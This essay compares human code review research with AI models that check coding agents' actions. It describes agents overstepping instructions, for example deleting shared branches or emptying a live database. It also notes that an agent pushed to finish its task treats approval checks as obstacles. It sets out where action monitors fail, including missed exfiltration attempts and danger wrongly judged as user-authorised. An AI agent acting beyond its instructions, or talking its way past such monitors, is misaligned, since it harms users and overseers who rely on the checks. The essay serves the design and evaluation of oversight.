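# What decades of code review research predict about AI reviewing AI actions

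## How code review works and how it resembles checking an AI agent

In code review, programmers other than the author read source code before a project accepts it. They look for defects and possible improvements, and decide whether the code goes in. Companies have done this in an organised way since the 1970s, and researchers have measured how many defects reviewers find for about as long. AI companies now give AI models a similar job. One model reads what another AI system proposes to do, and approves or blocks it. Decades of research on human reviewers may help predict where AI reviewers will fail, if the findings apply to AI at all.

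### From inspection meetings to web tools

Formal code review came from IBM. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan set out a procedure and justified it mainly on cost, arguing that fixing an error early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than fixing it late. An inspection normally had four participants: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, its coder and a tester. After an overview of the work, each participant studied the documents alone. They then met, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the material aloud, covering every branch of the logic at least once, while the group looked for errors. Afterwards the author fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes.

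The meeting was only for finding errors, and the group was not supposed to look for solutions. When the group recognised an error, the moderator recorded its type and severity and whether something was missing, wrong or superfluous, then moved on. The work was slow, and Fagan expected teams to cover about 150 lines of code an hour for systems software. He limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that, and he expected the whole process to take 90 to 100 person-hours.

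Fagan believed that the meeting found far more errors than the reading beforehand, but later researchers doubted it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Votta found inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, and that Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Open-source projects could not hold meetings because their contributors lived all over the world, so they reviewed by email. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) studied six such projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. The median change under review was between 11 and 32 lines, depending on the project. On some projects, trusted developers could commit a change (add it to the shared code) first and wait for reviewers to object.

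Most organisations have since moved the exchange into a web tool. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe the procedure at Google, which was then reviewing about 20,000 changes every working day. The author edits code, and the tool displays the change as a diff, which compares the old lines with the new, next to the results of automatic tests and code analysers. A reviewer comments on particular lines. The author answers or revises, and can merge the change into the shared code once the reviewer approves it. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, list the possible verdicts as accept, reject and rework.

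At Google, the median change has 24 lines and one reviewer, and it clears review in under four hours. Sadowski and colleagues cite a median of 263 lines for inspections at the telecoms company Lucent. Google keeps changes small as a deliberate policy, and the size limits that many teams quote, which come from records at Cisco, also encourage small changes.

This lighter kind of review is only partly for finding faults. Google introduced it chiefly to make programmers write code that others could understand. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study of teams at Microsoft, found that finding defects was the main motive for reviewing, but that reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. Of the 44 Google developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only 2 said that the comments had found a bug. This is weak evidence of poor reviewing, since most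 of those changes may have had no bug to find. But because human review has other benefits, counting the faults it catches understates its value. A model that checks an AI agent's actions doesn't have those side benefits, so the count is a fairer test of it.

### What an AI agent puts up for review

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step, often with no human input. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way and can access a programmer's files and passwords. A second AI can judge three things such an agent produces.

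A code change is the most familiar kind of agent action to review. Agents write more code than people can read thoroughly, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) recommends automated review as one check among several.

An action is a single step the agent proposes, such as running a command or sending data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An action reviewer is a model that approves or blocks actions before they run, and it is meant to stop ones like this deletion.

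A plan describes the steps an agent intends to take, and the agent shows it for approval before starting. People seem to read plans more carefully than requests to permit a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single-action requests. But approving a plan gives users less control than it appears to, because the agent chooses the commands later and can depart from the plan.

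Action reviewers work with less information than human code reviewers, who can ask the author when something puzzles them. Anthropic's action reviewer originally received only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removed the output of the agent's tools because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. The Codex reviewer gets the planned action and recent context, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

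The quantities differ too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do only limited damage. The other 720 went to the action reviewer, which denied 7.

| | Person reviewing a code change | AI model reviewing an agent's action |
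|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | A set of edits, often a few dozen lines | One step, such as a command, an upload or a deletion |
| What the reviewer can see | Old and new code, the author's description, test results, and the author's answers to questions | The proposed step, the user's requests and some of what came before |
| Who wrote it | A colleague, increasingly with AI help | An AI agent; in Claude Code and Codex it comes from the same company as the reviewer |
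| Whether a mistake can be undone | Usually, by restoring the earlier version | Often not, if the step deletes data or leaks a secret |
| How many items arrive | Sadowski and colleagues report a median of 4 a week per developer, or one every ten working hours | Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of decisions a day per user, so anything from a few to some tens an hour |
| How common real faults are | Unknown; Rigby and colleagues found that 6 to 8% of commits on three projects drew a comment | Unknown; in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues the reviewer denied about 1% of what it saw |

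The row on undoing mistakes explains how Anthropic divides the work. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the action reviewer, because version control, which stores earlier versions of the code, makes those edits visible later. The reviewer checks shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project. In the software projects Fagan studied, missing an error made it more expensive to fix, but if an agent wipes the only copy of a database, the data can't be recovered.

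### Five rates and one example

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes, 20 of which are faulty. The reviewer rejects 12 of the faulty changes and 4 of the 80 sound ones.

The base rate is the share of submissions that are faulty, here 20%. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of faulty submissions that the reviewer rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The miss rate is the remainder, 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound submissions that the reviewer rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The approval rate is the share of all submissions that the reviewer approves, here 76 sound ones and 8 faulty ones, or 84%. The same definitions apply to actions, with "harmful" in place of "faulty".

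If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f).

If the same reviewer checks 10,000 agent actions, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 60 and misses 40. It also blocks 5% of the 9,900 harmless actions, or 495 false alarms. The approval rate rises from 84% to about 94% although the reviewer's skill is unchanged, and roughly nine in ten of its rejections are now mistakes. When harm is rare, the designer of an action reviewer therefore has to keep the false-alarm rate very low, and the easiest way to do that is to block less, which lets more harm through.

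The formula also shows that an approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, because company logs supply only the left-hand side and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. They may well do so, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were harmful, so showing that users are careless requires other evidence.

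### The misses that nobody counts

Fagan had already defined the right measure, error detection efficiency, which is the number of errors an inspection found divided by the number in the product before the inspection. The moderator's log records the errors found, but nobody knows how many there were in total.

Fagan's best-known result shows the usual way around this problem. The insurer Aetna inspected both the design and the code of a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. He divided 38 by the total of 46 and got 82%. That total leaves out any errors still hidden after the six months, so 82% is best read as an upper limit.

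Today's review records are less detailed than Fagan's. Open-source developers do not log defects, so Rigby and colleagues counted the places where a reviewer inserted a comment in the quoted code. That count includes questions and misunderstandings as well as real defects. Reviewers customarily reply only when they have something to add, so an email archive does not distinguish someone who read a change and found nothing wrong from someone who never opened the message. The 6 to 8% in the table therefore measures how often reviewers commented, not how often they should have.

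Researchers have three main ways of supplying the missing number.

The first is the planted fault, a known fault that researchers put into the material themselves. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code. Partway through each session, it swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The catch rate is the share of testers who did not. But the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The experimenter also decides how obvious the fault is. The same is true of tests of models. Trębacz and colleagues built synthetic cases because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure anything. When Anthropic tested its action reviewer, the miss rate was 5.7% on synthetic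 attempts to smuggle data out and 17% on real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so the gap does not isolate the effect of using invented cases, but it is still a reason not to treat a score on invented cases as the rate in real use.

A second way to find what reviewers missed is to use later bug reports, which concern faults that really happened. The standard method is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller proposed in 2005. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) explains that SZZ takes the lines removed by a bug fix, looks up which earlier commit added them, and labels that commit as the one that probably introduced the bug. If a reviewer had approved that commit, the approval counts as a miss.

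SZZ often can't trace a bug to the change that introduced it. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study on the Linux kernel, points out that SZZ has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines, and that it can never identify a change that only deleted lines as the source of a bug. This gap matters because about half of the errors that the Aetna inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions rather than incorrect logic. The natural fix for a missing check is to add one. Bug reports may therefore undercount omissions in particular, as well as missing the faults that no user reports.

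The third way is to have experts label a sample. This is hard for agents, because the experts have to judge what the user authorised as well as what the command does. Overwriting a project's shared history, for example, can do serious damage, but it can also be what the user asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its AI reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

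Labels also miss whatever the people who supplied them missed. Each of Anthropic's 52 real cases was included because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are therefore absent, and those are probably the hard ones to catch. With so few cases, a single one changes the miss rate by about two percentage points. Trębacz and colleagues tested how readily the Codex reviewer approves actions by running it on requests that users had approved. This is a reasonable way to measure friction, but it assumes that every action a user approved was sound.

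### When a human finding should carry over

A well-run study may show that people miss more faults under some condition. Whether a model will do the same depends on why people missed them and whether that cause also exists in the model. Commonly suspected causes are tiredness, motive, missing knowledge and limited memory.

Tiredness is presumably the reason for Fagan's two-hour limit, and it showed up in the Anthropic experiment, where testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model's block rate stayed flat, so advice meant to keep reviewers fresh has no obvious purpose for a model.

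The resemblance is less clear-cut when it comes to motive. Fagan insisted that managers must never use inspection results to appraise programmers, and Google's developers complained of colleagues who withheld approval to get their way. A model has no career or grudges, but training can still bias it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimised to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval check as another obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate model with a narrower job.

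Missing knowledge clearly affects both human code reviewers and AI action reviewers. The Microsoft study found that understanding the change was the main difficulty in reviewing, and an AI reviewer that cannot see where a job's name came from has the same difficulty. Findings about human reviewers that stem from missing knowledge are the most likely to apply to AI reviewers.

The limits of human memory are a poor guide to how well a model will review a long record. A person can keep only so much of a large change in mind, while a model can take in a long record at once. But Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse on agents that overstepped when it also saw the agent's messages and tool output. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the decision. More material can therefore make a model's reviews worse too, possibly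 for different reasons than in people, and only tests on models can show how much.

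## Experiments on how the size and order of a change affect what people catch

Reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults in a large change than in a small one, probably for three reasons. A large change has more text to read, it has more links between its parts to hold in mind, and it takes longer to review, so attention may fade before the end. Perhaps only some of these causes affect an AI model. Experiments with planted faults can partly separate the causes, because the researcher chooses what to vary, but such experiments are fairly rare. Davila and Nunes found that researchers have mostly tested aids for reviewers on stored data, without human subjects.

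### The same fault in a small change and a large one

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) reports an experiment that 50 people finished, 46 of them professionals. Each person reviewed a small change and then two large ones, all from the text editor jEdit, which none of them had worked on. The researchers added faults to the few already in the changes and asked participants to report only code that would not work correctly.

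| | Files | Lines shown | Faults | Average catch rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 2 | 31 | 3 | 59% | 8 minutes |
| Large change A | 7 | 490 | 9 | 35% | 24 minutes |
| Large change B | 7 | 233 | 10 | 35% | 27 minutes |

These averages are for different faults, some of which are harder to spot than others. For a fairer comparison, the researchers planted one type of fault in both sizes of change, a function call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants caught it (76%). Change A, a large one, contained two such swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed A straight after the small change, 9 caught one of them (36%) and 8 caught the other (32%). Everyone in this group who caught a swap in A had also caught the one in the small change.

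The effect is large, but text, links and the length of the task all grew together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused it. People also read the large changes much faster, at about 9 lines a minute in B and 20 in A, compared with 4 in the small change. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or whether people put less effort into them. Reviewers caught the same share of faults in A and B even though A had twice as much text, but B had more complicated logic, so the comparison doesn't show that text alone matters little. The results therefore neither support nor undermine the popular limit of 200 to 400 lines per review.

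The small change always came first, so tiredness could have added to the difference. It probably didn't add much, because people caught the swaps in A about equally often whether A was their second review or their third.

### Faults that lie in two places

A reviewer has to compare two files to see the swap in the small change, which let users rearrange the columns in a list of files. One file defines a function, `columnMoved(from, to)`, which takes a column's old position and then its new one. Another file calls it when the user moves a column, but passes the new position first. The definition and the call each look sensible alone, and the computer accepts the positions in either order because both are whole numbers.

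Suppose the columns are Size, Type and Date, and Size moves to the end. The screen now shows Type, Date, Size, but because of the swap, the program moves the third column to first place in its own records and stores Date, Size, Type. If Size moves by only one place, the swapped call still produces the right order, so a quick trial might not reveal the fault.

An agent's plan can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in step 2 the agent connects its test program to a company's live database to look up how the tables are laid out. In step 9 it runs the tests, which begin by emptying every table. Step 2 is harmless by itself and running tests is routine, but together they delete the company's data. To catch the problem, a person reading the plan must still remember step 2 when they reach step 9. An action reviewer that sees only the command to run the tests cannot catch it.

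People rely on working memory, which holds information while they think, to connect distant steps or files. Baum and colleagues measured it in 45 of their participants by having them memorise letters while doing sums. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the faults whose parts lay in different places (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was about zero for the other faults. A high score seemed necessary for finding many of the scattered faults, but plenty of high scorers missed them too. Reviewing time predicted the total number of faults found better than memory scores did, with about one more fault found for each extra quarter of an hour.

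When a fault has two parts, the distance between them may be what makes it hard to find. In the small change, where the definition and the call appeared one after the other, people caught the swap 76% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for the two faults that each lay in a single place. In change B they caught 21% of the scattered faults and 41% of the others, but in change A the two rates were equal. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different faults.

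Working memory may not fully explain the size effect. If large changes overload it, people with low memory scores should have had a larger drop in performance than others when they moved from the small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, although their sample may have been too small to detect it.

The same experiment included a more direct test, which kept the text of a large change the same and varied its order. Some participants saw related parts grouped together, and others saw them scattered. When each file was kept in one piece, the median reviewer found 8.7 faults an hour with the grouped order and 5.5 with the scattered one, but only 18 people took part in that comparison and the difference could be due to chance. In a second comparison, where the order could also split up files, the grouped order did better by the median and the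 scattered order did better by the mean. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so the experiment doesn't settle whether order matters.

### Splitting a mixed change in two

Some changes are large because they combine two unrelated jobs. Programmers call these changes tangled and usually advise splitting them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this advice on 12 software developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. The participants reviewed about 100 lines of edits, with three planted faults, across seven files of a small arcade game. The edits gave one enemy a new behaviour and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants reviewed them as one change, and the other half reviewed them as two separate changes. Because the amount of text stayed the same, the experiment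 isolates the effect of combining unrelated jobs.

| | One tangled change (14 people) | Two separate changes (14 people) | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | Yes |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | Yes |

Splitting the changes did not help people find more faults, and they understood the purpose of the edits equally well either way. The only clear gain was fewer false alarms, counted here as individual comments. In recordings of the participants' screens, di Biase and colleagues noticed that people with separate changes more often opened related files before making up their minds, and they think this is why those people raised fewer false alarms. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on seven false alarms in total.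 The researchers also tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely.

The lack of a gain in faults found is weak evidence too. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A tangled change of 100 lines may also be too short to strain reviewers, and splitting might matter more at 500 lines.

Splitting a change can also do harm if it separates the pieces of code a reviewer needs to see a fault. If the definition of `columnMoved` were in one change and the faulty call in another, a reviewer who saw only one of them could not find the mistake. Baum and colleagues also ask what happens when people can only make changes smaller by dividing them unnaturally, a question none of these experiments answers. Approving an agent's actions one by one is an extreme case of such division.

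### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list the files of a change in alphabetical order, and many reviewers follow that order. In more than half of reviews, the reviewer starts with the first file displayed, according to slides by Bacchelli (2022). If attention fades during a review, people should be more likely to miss faults in the last files.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) first looked for this effect in the records of 138 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Across 219,476 changes, files further down the list received fewer comments. The link was weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2), but it remained after they allowed for the number of lines changed and whether the file contained tests. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, saw the same pattern in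 a commercial project, the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA. However, comments are only a rough guide to scrutiny, because a reviewer who sees the same problem in several files may comment on it once, near the top, and leave the author to fix the rest.

The experiment that followed is better evidence. Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 people to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one fault in the first file and a different one in the last, then swapped these two files for about half the participants. Everyone reviewed the same text and the two faulty files had no links to each other, so the design isolates position from the other two causes.

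One fault was in a shop's discount rule. The documentation promised 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When the file with this fault came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) caught it. When the file came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, so the catch rate was about two fifths lower. The reported 64% reduction is in the odds, which are the number of people who caught the fault divided by the number who missed it. The odds fell from 34/22, or 1.55, to 18/32, or 0.56.

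The other fault was a missing `break`, a statement that ends one case in a list of alternatives, and it doubled the shipping cost for British customers. When this fault came first, 26 of 50 people caught it (52%), compared with 24 of 56 when it came last (43%), a difference that could well be chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that an experienced reader recognises a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, whereas catching the discount fault requires carefully comparing the documentation with the code. They may be right, but the experiment had too few participants to show that position matters more for one fault than for the other.

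Less time on the last file may explain much of the effect. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Baum and colleagues saw a similar drop between reviews, with people spending about a third less time on their second large change than on their first and finding about a fifth fewer faults. Reviewers don't seem to notice that position influences them. After the experiment on file order, 73% of participants denied that the order had affected whether they found the discount fault.

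The effect of file order on reviews in real projects is less clear. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 changes on GitHub. They labelled a file as faulty if the next change to it was a bug fix, which they identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmer's description. The share of faulty files rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Even this small rise is doubtful, because the method labels more than half of all files as faulty and so probably counts a lot of ordinary maintenance. Also, only changes with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size. More convincingly, they found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 9%.

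A tool can easily put the riskiest files first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a test of a new file order with 29 expert reviewers, who wrote 23% more comments and were 8% better at picking out the files that needed attention. But some file has to come last, so reordering helps only if the tool can predict where the faults are.

### From a short task to daily work

These experiments are better at comparing conditions than at measuring how much reviewers miss at work. Fregnan and colleagues randomly assigned which file each participant saw first, so the difference in catch rate for the discount fault is probably a real effect of position. The catch rates themselves depend on the faults the researchers chose and on conditions that are unusual at work. Participants reviewed unfamiliar code and could not question its author. Faults were also far more common than usual. The small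 jEdit change had about one for every ten lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". People who keep finding faults have a reason to keep looking, but a reviewer at work may see many sound changes in a row.

People who finish a voluntary task are not typical either. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the small review completed the experiment, and those who gave up had less practice and had done worse on that review. The researchers expect stronger effects in a more representative group. The setting also made a difference. Developers from one company, who took part one at a time in a quiet room, caught 43% of the faults, while volunteers on their own computers caught 36%. In the experiment on splitting, more than half of the 28 participants were students, and differences in experience add noise that makes a real benefit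 harder to detect in a group of that size.

All three experiments were also short. The longest, on the jEdit changes, took the typical participant 84 minutes. Sessions that short can't show the effect of months of reviewing, during which people get to know the code but may also get used to approving it.

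## Experiments on expertise, checklists and seeing someone else's comments

Besides making changes smaller, a team can try to catch more faults by picking more experienced reviewers, telling reviewers what to look for, or showing them someone else's comments. In experiments, a single sentence of instruction has made a large difference to how well reviewers find faults, but years of experience have made little difference.

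### Three kinds of expertise

An experienced reviewer may have programmed for many years, know the code under review, or know the kind of fault it contains, but not necessarily all three. A developer with 15 years of Java experience may never have opened the files being reviewed, or may not have heard that a certain way of protecting passwords is no longer safe.

Years of programming are the easiest measure of expertise to collect, but they predict little about how well someone finds faults. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which 30 hired developers searched a small web application for seven known vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit). Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report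 more false ones, so some of the apparent differences in skill may have been differences in how readily they reported a problem.

Braz and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had developed software professionally for at least three years. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the experiment was about security. Eighty of them reviewed a version that put an employee's ID straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter part of a command instead of an ID. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook vulnerability. The other 66 reviewed a version that let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number was positive, so anyone who entered minus five days would receive money. After the first review, the researchers warned everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without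 naming it, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Caught only after the warning | 13 of the remaining 28 | 7 of the remaining 52 |
| Never caught | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

Both faults come from failing to check what a user enters, and both have a simple fix. The large gap suggests that reviewers mostly recognise faults they have met before. The comparison isn't perfect, because the database command is visible on the page, whereas the other fault requires the reader to imagine an odd input. But the participants' explanations also point to familiarity, since those who caught the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had dealt with it before.

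In the first review, people who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code and people who reviewed code often were more likely to catch the fault. Years of professional work and years of Java did not predict who caught it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an experiment with 29 professionals. Years of programming did not predict whether a person found a planted issue, but people with more experience were more confident in their reviews, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for every ten years. An experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit of experience, but a senior reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to trust their approval.

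These experiments provide the least evidence about one kind of expertise, knowledge of the code under review. Braz and colleagues wrote new code so that nobody would have an advantage, and the code in the jEdit experiment was also new to everyone. The evidence on such knowledge comes mainly from the records of projects where people who knew the files took part in the review. This is a serious gap in predicting how AI reviewers will do, because a language model has been trained on descriptions of most published kinds of fault but may have no information about a particular company's servers or which files a user cares about. A stronger model doesn't necessarily have more of this information, though a written rule about what an agent may touch can supply some of it.

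### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Some participants in the holiday experiment knew enough to catch the fault but hadn't been looking for it. Most of those who found the SQL injection after the warning said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Surveys show the same gap between what reviewers know and what they look for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers what they focus on during review, and only 9 mentioned security. When the researchers then brought up security, 111 said they always consider it.

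In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps to remind reviewers about security at the start of a review. They asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. They had planted two vulnerabilities in the code. The program copied the user's private details into a log file when the database reported an error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. One group of reviewers received no special instructions. A second group read a definition of a vulnerability and a statement that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups read the same text and also received a checklist.

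| Instructions | People | Caught the leak into the log | Caught the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist of 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist of 7 questions chosen for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Counting both faults together, people with security instructions had a catch rate of 54%, about four and a half times the 12% rate of those without them. The researchers describe people with the instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The effect is still much larger than any in the experiments on file order or splitting.

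The one person who caught the leak without instructions worked at a bank that warns its staff about private data in logs, so in effect their employer had already given them the instruction.

The gain may be smaller at work. An unusual request to look for security issues suggests there is something to find, and reviewers who see the same sentence on every change may stop noticing it. The instruction may also have drawbacks that the experiment did not measure. Braz and colleagues do not report false alarm rates, and they planted no ordinary bugs that a reviewer searching for vulnerabilities might overlook. The holiday code did contain one, which 76 of the 146 participants found in their first review. Nobody found it in the second review, after being warned about a vulnerability, and some participants mistook it for the vulnerability and missed the real one.

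An AI action reviewer probably already has most of the benefit of such an instruction, because its only job is to look for harmful actions. A general AI code reviewer may not, because if its prompt asks only for a review, it could comment mostly on style and naming, as people do. Teams using one would do well to ask explicitly for the faults they fear most.

### Why checklists add so little

Both checklists in the security experiment included questions that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities, yet people with a checklist caught about as many as people with only the instruction. A small benefit could have gone undetected in groups of 35 to 41 people, but a large one, like the instruction's, would have been visible.

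Missing knowledge explains part of the failure. Most people who had a checklist and still missed the MD5 fault said they didn't know enough to recognise it. One had considered the choice of method during the review and judged it a good one. Asking whether the code uses a safe method doesn't help a reviewer who believes MD5 is safe. A few participants also read the checklist only after they had finished reviewing, or ignored it.

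Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. According to Braz and colleagues, Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist caught more faults and raised half as many false alarms, while Akinola and Osofisan found that a checklist made no significant difference for students working in different places. Rong and colleagues, who also tested students, concluded that a checklist can help guide a review. Beginners may gain more than professionals because they can learn from a checklist what reviewers normally look for, but these experiments did not compare the two groups directly.

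### Requirements documents and assigned fault types

A requirements document, which describes what a program should do before anyone writes it, is more like an agent's plan than code is. A programmer can test code by running it, but the reader of a requirements document or a plan has to imagine the result and compare it with what the customer or user wants. Both are also prone to omissions, ambiguity and contradictions. A plan might move a database without backing it up, delete "old" files without defining "old", or refer to the test server in one step and the live server in the next.

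Porter, Votta and Basili published the best-known experiment on reading software requirements documents in 1995, with 48 graduate students. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent. Teams of three looked for faults in two documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. Each member read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a list. The first document had 42 known faults and the second had 26, all of which had arisen naturally.

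The experiment compared three ways of reading:

- Unguided readers received a general description of the types of fault and searched for all of them in their own way.
- Checklist readers all received the same list of detailed questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- Readers with an assigned fault type each followed a procedure for finding one type. One member of the team looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

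| Average share of known faults that a team reported | Unguided | Checklist | Assigned fault types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

Teams with assigned types did best on both documents, in both groups of people. Checklists did not help, and professionals did significantly worse with one than without. The checklist came from questions large companies used at the time, so it is hard to blame the result on a badly written list.

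Porter and Votta think that people who all have the same broad task tend to find and miss the same faults. Separate tasks reduce the overlap, and a procedure also gives the reader definite steps, whereas a reader with a checklist has to work out how to answer each question. The result is more impressive because the assigned procedures covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. In the student experiment, people assigned one type of fault were no worse than others at finding the remaining types.

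The numbers for professionals are less reliable than those for students, because each professional figure in the table averages only two teams. The design also doesn't rule out that better teams happened to use the assigned types, because a team that started with them had to keep them for the second document. The researchers feared that people could not return to their old way of reading. Still, the students and the professionals showed the same pattern, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

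The students also outperformed the professionals with every method. The students' course was about formal methods, which describe software in precise mathematical notation, and most of the text in the two documents was in such notation. Relevant knowledge may again have mattered more than years of work, although the professionals also chose when to read and may have put in less effort.

A company could copy the successful method by having an AI model read an agent's plan several times, each time with a procedure for finding one kind of fault. One pass might list everything the plan deletes and check that each item has a backup. Another might check that every step refers to the same server. The human result is a good reason to test this, but it may not apply to models. The requirements documents were 24 and 31 pages long, and people had two hours to read them. A model that reads a one-page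 plan in seconds may be able to apply a whole checklist without running out of time or attention.

### When someone else has already commented

Reviewers often see colleagues' comments before they form an opinion, and this can lead them to add faults to their list or drop some. At the meetings in the requirements experiment, professional teams first noticed an average of 5% of the known faults, but they failed to report another 7% that a member had found while reading alone. Among students, the gain was 4% and the loss was 7%. Porter and Votta suggest that people may have let colleagues talk them out of some faults and forgotten others.

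Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues (2020) in which 85 people, 57 of them practitioners, reviewed code with or without comments from an earlier reviewer. The comments helped people find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have missed. A comment that mentions an unusual type of fault may work much like the instruction to look for security issues, by reminding people to check for it.

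A complete review from a machine was less helpful in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. The 29 professionals made 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first condition, they started from nothing. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. For the third, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told participants that a machine had produced it. The programs contained 48 planted issues in all. Most concerned structure or documentation, and the rest were functional faults such as a wrong calculation.

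| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review supplied | Complete review supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

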